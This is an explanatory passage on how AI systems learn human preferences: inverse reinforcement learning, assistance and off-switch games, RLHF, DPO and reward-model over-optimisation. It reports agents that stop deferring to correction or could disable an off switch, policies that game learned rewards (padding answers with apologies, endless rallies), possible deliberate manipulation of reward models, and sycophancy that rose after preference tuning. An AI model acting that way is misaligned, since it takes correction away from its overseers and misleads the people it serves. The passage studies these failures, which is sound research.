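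Many different mixtures of routes can produce the same averages. Maximum-entropy methods choose the most random of these mixtures, so that the estimate doesn't add preferences the expert never showed. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its reward, so good routes are much more likely than bad ones, but bad ones still happen. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises a feature's weight when the expert collects more of that feature than the current model predicts, and lowers it when the expert collects less. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a version of this method as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

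Bayesian methods keep several candidates and give each a probability. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward R and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that someone with that reward would have behaved as observed:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The likelihood depends on a model of how people make mistakes. The usual one is "noisy rationality", in which a person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β measures how error-prone the person is. If the value of one of two options is higher by d, the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/β)), so large mistakes are less likely than small ones.

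Suppose that a robot is learning from a human courier, who can walk through a crowded lobby or go round it. The robot thinks it equally likely that the courier's goal is to be careful or to be quick. For a careful courier, going round is 2 points better. For a quick one, it is 1 point worse. With β at 1, a careful courier goes round with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and a quick one with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The robot sees the courier go round:

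P(careful) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

A second trip round the lobby raises this to 0.91, and a third to 0.97. Under the model, repeated trips are also evidence against the reward of zero, because an indifferent courier would go round only half the time.

The approach has worked on difficult tasks. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe a system that learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Others have used the approach to predict taxi drivers' routes. In both cases, the people observed were skilled, so it was reasonable to assume they acted nearly optimally.

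### The written reward as evidence

An agent can also treat the reward function a person writes as evidence of what that person wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but in use the robot encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise. A robot that maximises this reward as written will drive across the lava if that route is shorter.

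Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Suppose the robot considers two possibilities for Alice's real goal, one that forbids lava and one that ignores it. On her maps, the same paths are best under both, so she would have been equally likely to write the same reward under either. The robot should therefore remain as unsure about lava as it was before seeing her reward. It can be much surer about grass, because her maps contained grass and a badly wrong weight on it would have led to bad paths.

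An agent using inverse reward design would take the lack of a penalty for breaking vases as a sign of indifference only if the corridors the designer had in mind contained vases.

The robot also has to account for its uncertainty when it plans. If a step on lava is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead samples plausible rewards and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. In simulations with lava on 5% of the test map, it entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally, even when it received only noisy sensor readings and had no category for lava. It did less well when Alice's reward relied on a program that sorted terrain into the three known types, which could mistake lava for a target.

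A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have welcomed, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their model also treats a designer's mistakes as random. But the designers in Booth and colleagues' experiment mostly made the same mistake. They judged each situation on its own and forgot that rewards add up, so treating their errors as random would lead to wrong conclusions about their goals.

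### A game with one shared reward

A robot that learns from someone's behaviour that the person wants coffee in the morning should help the person get some, not try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the definition of the problem. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows.

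When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that staples are much more valuable and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The best plan for the pair is for the person to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

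Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people behave efficiently, but efficient behaviour is not always the most useful thing to show a robot. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, robots performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that collected the most reward.

The robot in turn has a reason to ask questions, since knowing more about θ helps it earn more of the shared reward. Stuart Russell, a co-author of this work, sees the robot's uncertainty about θ as a basis for safety. An agent with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell and his co-authors propose designing machines that learn the right purpose from people instead of being given a fixed one.

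*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out the argument for a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A perfectly rational person who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E(max(U, 0)). This is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching itself off.

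Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the person would stop the bad action. The robot leaves its off switch alone because it can learn about U from the person's decision. If people pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be the better choice.

### When deference runs out

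The reason to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, and even a small chance of human error can reverse the order. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and e the probability that the person makes the wrong decision:

waiting = 10(p − e), acting = 10(2p − 1)

Waiting is better than acting only if the robot's estimated chance of being wrong, 1 − p, is greater than the person's error rate, e. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot stops deferring once p exceeds 90%.

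The paper's model assumes noisy rationality, so the person's mistakes depend on the stakes, but the incentive fades for the same reasons. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

Sometimes a robot should stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. The danger is that a robot with a poor model of the person can quickly become confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the human courier wants to be careful but walks through the lobby out of habit. Under noisy rationality, a careful courier does this with probability 0.12 and a quick one with probability 0.73, and the robot counts each trip as separate evidence. After ten trips, it puts the odds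 at about 75 million to one that the courier wants to be quick. It then expects to gain almost nothing by asking. The robot may also become confident in a wrong goal because the right one was never among its candidates.

Making the robot permanently unsure is a poor solution, because a robot that learns little from people is of little use to them. In the off-switch model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. The person is also the robot's only source of information about U in the model. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

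*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot can ignore correction even in a very simple task. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure in which two blocks are already stacked. The tall design needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low design needs a block at the side next. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and initially assigns the low design a probability of 0.3.

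The person wants the low design and puts a block at the side. Someone building the low design would certainly do this, and someone building the tall design would do it half the time, so the robot's probability for the low design rises only from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46. The tall design is still more likely, so the robot completes it by adding a block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, which also completes the tall design. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the low design is below one in three, nothing the person does in that turn can prevent this mistake, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

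The remedy is to treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the tall design and knew how the robot interprets moves would put a block on top, because this leaves no doubt. A block at the side therefore means the low design. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in a particular class of games, while assistance games in general are usually too hard to solve in real time. Earlier research had warned that such robots may misread people who aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. This helps in the block task, where people can learn how the robot reacts, but not when a robot learns from recordings of people who didn't know it would be watching.

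### What people want and how they err

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a robot can't learn both people's goals and how they make mistakes from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

A man sets his alarm for six every morning, turns it off and sleeps until eight. He may want to get up at six but give in to tiredness, or he may want to sleep until eight and set the alarm out of habit. He might even want to be awake all night but always act against that goal. All three explanations predict the same behavior, but a household robot has to determine which is right before it decides whether to wake him.

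Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into a policy π, so p(R) = π. For any reward, some planner fits the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Collecting more observations doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

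Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. The main result is that simplicity doesn't help here, if it means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Some absurd explanations are very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
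- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour take hardly more code than the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer, since it also has to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. The argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. It covers "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

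The argument resembles David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. But people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that designers could give these to an agent. One might be that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. Under that assumption, if the man complains every day about oversleeping, the robot should wake him. The Stanford notes mention people who demonstrated good driving in a simulator and later thought they had driven too aggressively. A car that used the same assumption would drive more gently than they did. But a complaint is also behaviour, and someone could in principle complain about getting exactly what they want, so the agent needs the assumption before it can learn anything from the complaint.

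Other researchers model particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with their tendency to plan only a few steps ahead or to give too much weight to the present. This can correct for the biases included in the model, but psychologists have described hundreds. A more ambitious approach would explain many biases with a single theory that treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

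These replies show that inference from behaviour can work, but the designer still has to specify a model of human error instead of a reward. This may well be easier, because driving and cooking need different rewards, while one good model of how people forget, procrastinate and misjudge risks could serve for both. A fault in that model would also affect both tasks.

### People who are still finding out

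Most of these methods treat the person's way of acting as fixed. But someone who has just joined a film service may try a dozen genres before discovering they like thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in such a case. The observer sees which films the person chooses, but not how much they enjoy them.

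They first assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what the person likes best simply by assuming that the latest choice is the favourite. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's own. But the observer can't learn the rest of the person's preferences. Someone who picks a thriller every night may dislike everything else or may enjoy all genres equally. Thrillers are never a poor choice in either case, so no method can tell which is true.

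The observer can learn more if the person is noisily rational and their own estimates of what they like gradually become accurate. Suppose that over many evenings the person picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β at 1, comedies are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 points less than thrillers, and documentaries ln(60/10) ≈ 1.79 points less. The observer learns about second and third choices from the evenings when the person doesn't pick their favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this method. The observer's average error goes to zero if the person learns fast enough and keeps trying every genre.

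Noisy rationality is again a strong assumption, and the researchers note that it doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. Their model also assumes that the person has fixed tastes to discover, so it leaves out tastes that change with experience or that the recommendations shape. Without an assumption of this kind, the service can identify that the person likes thrillers, but it has no basis for a suggestion once they have seen them all.

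## Training a reward model on people's judgements

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task. Nobody can show Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg, how to do a backflip, and it's unclear how to write a reward function for one. But a person who watches two attempts can usually tell which looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on such comparisons and used it to teach Hopper to do a backflip.

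The argument for this method is that people can often recognise good behaviour they can neither specify nor demonstrate. For example, an experienced driver can tell at once which of two journeys was better.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their argument on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They find this plausible because most people manage to learn each other's intentions, and because neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

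Some evidence supports the second assumption. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, a method in which people rate an agent's actions as they watch. The trained agent did better at the task than its trainers did when they tried it themselves.

The assumption that answers are easier to judge than to produce can fail for yes-or-no questions. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold and the agent answers "yes", the engineer can't judge the answer without working it out. Leike and colleagues reply that the engineer could also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

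### Two clips at a time

Christiano and colleagues' method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
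3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of clips for people to compare, and their answers correct the reward model. To save people effort, the system trains several copies of the reward model and shows people the pairs of clips on which the copies' predictions differ most. This crude rule for choosing pairs made some tasks harder to learn.

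The method discards pairs of clips that the person marked "can't tell". The reward model still gives both clips a number, so it ranks options that the person declined to rank, as the completeness condition requires.

To fit the reward model, the method needs a formula that turns rewards into choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

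P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)) )

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, it is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The model is also the noisy rationality of inverse reinforcement learning, applied to a choice between clips.

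Training minimises the loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of:

−log P(the clip the person chose)

If the reward model rates the chosen clip 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the lower-rated clip instead, the loss is 1.31, and the update changes the two clips' total rewards by more. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first clip, the loss is lowest when the model rates that clip about 1 point higher. The reward model thus learns how much better one clip is from how often people choose it, without anyone scoring the clips.

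The formula implies that people almost never choose the wrong clip when the difference is large, but people can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. A mistake on a pair whose totals differ by 10 then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the reward model less.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. In tests on simulated robots, agents trained on comparisons also performed much better than agents trained on scores. In Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

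### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To measure how well this worked, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function and hid the reward from the agent. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen. They compared agents trained on people's choices with agents trained on the true reward. They also trained agents on the choices of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

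On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although learning was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually leads to success, which would make its rewards denser than the original ones.

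The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With the program's choices, agents matched or came close to the results of training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came close in Seaquest and Qbert. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never reached those results. People's choices were usually about as useful as the program's or slightly less useful. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on people's choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

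In two cases, people's choices worked better than the true reward or the program's choices. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. The raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and their agent outperformed one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. The researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. Both are forms of reward shaping. The raters' preferences need not take the form of a potential, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

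The raters on these tasks followed written rules. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to break ties by its height. The benchmark results therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already put into words.

The backflip is closer to the method's intended use. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300, the Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and had no score for measuring the results, so the evidence is in the videos.

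People have to keep comparing clips during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips did not cover. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

### Learning what to do and how to do it

Leike and colleagues built a research programme on having one network, the reward model, learn what to achieve and another, the policy, learn how to achieve it. They wanted to solve what they call the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as their users intend.

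Separating the reward model from the agent has several advantages. The user judges only the outcome, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which actions led to it. If the user demonstrated the task instead, they would have to know those actions, and the agent would be unlikely to become much better than them. The reward model predicts people's judgements, so people don't have to rate everything the agent does, which may amount to weeks of play. Developers can also use an existing reward model with a more capable agent, although Pan and colleagues' experiments show that a more capable agent can do worse at the intended task when the reward is flawed.

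The separation also helps developers find the cause of bad behaviour. If a courier robot breaks a vase, they can check the score the reward model gave that delivery: a high score means the fault is in the reward model, and a low one means it is in the policy. Leike and colleagues add that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. That is true of the training process, but the CoinRun experiment showed that inspecting the reward isn't enough to tell which goal the agent has learned.

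The programme was meant to solve every problem of a badly specified reward at once, including side effects and tampering with the off switch. If raters mark down deliveries in which a robot breaks a vase, the reward model may learn that people dislike damage and also give a low score to a robot that runs over a cable. Whether it does depends on the clips the raters saw and on how the model generalises from them. Leike and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed. They leave aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. For tasks too complex for people to judge, they propose using agents trained in the same way to help with the evaluation.

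### From clips to answers

A language model that has only learned to predict web text may continue a question with more questions, since that is how some web pages go on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used people's judgements to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The procedure became the standard form of RLHF:

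1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and supervised learning trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these with the same loss as for the clips.
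3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 prompts that came without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO adjusted the policy to raise the score, with a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of the first stage.

The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. So the models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice did.

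In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

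Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT model about 73% of the time over one trained only on demonstrations. Training on people's judgements had therefore taught the model something that their demonstrations had not, though the experiment doesn't show which kind of data improves a model more per hour of human work.

InstructGPT still made things up in 21% of answers that were supposed to use only the information provided, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original type of training into the last stage.

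The trade-offs of reward design remained when people judged the answers. If a user asks for something harmful, a helpful answer differs from a harmless one. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. These instructions set priorities that a designer would otherwise have written into a reward function as weights. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. These people were not the users who had written the prompts, and may have misread what those users wanted.

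### A penalty for drifting

The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. A policy that maximised its score without restriction could move to text that nobody had judged. RLHF therefore maximises:

E( r(x,y) ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π_ref the starting model, usually the one trained on demonstrations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's answers. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. An answer that has become ten times as likely counts as ln 10, or about 2.3, in this average. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, since without it the best policy would always give the single answer with the highest score.

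This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into:

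β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose the starting model answers a question curtly 90% of the time and helpfully 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the helpful answer 2 points higher. With β at 1, the helpful answer's weight grows from 0.1 to 0.1 × e², or 0.74, while the curt answer's weight stays at 0.9. The best policy then answers helpfully 45% of the time. With β at 0.5 the figure is 86%, and with β at 4 it is 15%. An answer the starting model would never give keeps a probability of 0, however high its score.

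### Training on preferences without a reward model

Developers can't calculate π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. PPO approaches π* by trial and error, which requires a separate reward model and a constant supply of new answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoid both by rearranging the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy. Any policy π then implies a reward for which it would be the best policy. This reward includes a term for Z(x), but when people compare two answers to the same prompt, only the difference in reward affects their choice. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels.

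Let w be the answer a person preferred, l the one they rejected, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) the comparison formula from before. Then:

P(w preferred to l) = σ( β log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to minimise the negative log of this probability over a collection of comparisons. This is the same loss used to train a reward model, but with the reward computed from the language model's own probabilities.

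If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the formula predicts that people will choose the preferred answer 80% of the time. If β is 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, to give the same 80%. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the starting model.

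Each update gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make the model produce degenerate text. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy in theory if people's choices follow the comparison formula. But in its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed collection of comparisons, so people don't judge the agent's new behaviour. The endless rallies in Pong show what can go wrong when they don't. DPO also uses one network for both the goal and the behaviour, so it loses the separation between them that Leike and colleagues valued.

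### Human preferences alongside verifiable rewards

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek used automatic checks rather than a learned reward model for R1-Zero's reasoning, because it had found that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. The company also abandoned reward models that score each step of an argument, partly because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct.

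Such checks can't assess whether a reply is clear or tactful, so laboratories still use some form of preference training for these qualities. Alongside *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA released the reward model it used for RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an RLHF stage as well as one with verifiable rewards. Its reward model is a language model that first writes about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores and ranks them. NVIDIA trained this kind of judge partly on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that such judges generalise better than reward models that only output a score, which lowers the risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA still adds a hand-written adjustment for length and a bonus for good, concise answers.

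Some developers collect few or no new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model and takes only the prompts from a public collection of human preferences. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised training, followed by preference tuning with DPO and then reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the preference pairs simply treat an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after preference tuning, and that the change persisted through the training on verifiable rewards.

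Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages workers for "preference selection" and that training aims at the values in a written constitution. It does not say how much the workers contribute. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but reveal little about how they do it.

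*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in replacing people's comparisons. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped reward models that output a single score and instead has a language model judge answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The paper reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations and describes the scoring as highly robust. However, the same network writes and judges the answers, so a mistake about what makes a good answer could affect both the writing and the judging.

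Using rubrics is a partial return to specifying the goal in writing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one number. Someone therefore has to choose the criteria and how to combine them, as with the eight terms of a driving reward. But a criterion can now be "the reply is considerate", whereas the designer of a driving reward would have had to translate considerate driving into speeds and distances.

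## How a learned reward fails under optimisation

A reward model is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including anything the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained on it can raise its score by adding unnecessary apologies.

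Researchers call this over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls.

### A rare answer with a high score

A flaw in a learned reward can be almost invisible before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model answers a prompt in one of three ways. It gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a poor one (0.4) only 2% of the time. The reward model scores the poor answer highest.

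Suppose the scores are 5 for the good answer, 3 for the mediocre one and 6 for the poor one. Over the answers the model normally gives, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.83, because the poor answer is so rare. The table shows the best policy under the RLHF objective, in which a smaller β allows more drift from the starting model:

| | Good | Mediocre | Poor | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
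| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 1 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.2 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Stronger optimisation replaces the good answers with the poor one.

The damage from a reward model's errors depends on whether they are concentrated on the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

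### A large model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation takes a very large number of human judgements. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against each. Finally, they used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

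At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score went on rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

R is the improvement over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. At the peak the slope is zero:

a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1

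With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. It falls to zero at d = 7.4, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. A developer who watched only the reward model's score could not detect either point.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula because it fitted their results, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They had stronger evidence for a similar formula, d(a − bd), which describes best-of-n sampling. In this method, the policy stays the same and produces n answers, and the reward model picks one. They fitted this second formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

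The same pattern appears with other kinds of learned or written judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions with rubrics as the source of reward. Its score on a separate gold measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

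### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models could be optimised further before the gain peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the models grew. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and the gain there rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than one might expect. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as wide. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward that weaker ones had not. Two policy sizes are too few to establish how size affects overoptimisation,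 and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

Random noise that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall, because higher scores would still indicate better answers. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is still, on average, 1 point better. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far too long to be useful.

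More comparisons widen that range, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models in this study were barely better than chance, and the researchers found no clean formula for what happened above that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain ∝ √min(K, log M)

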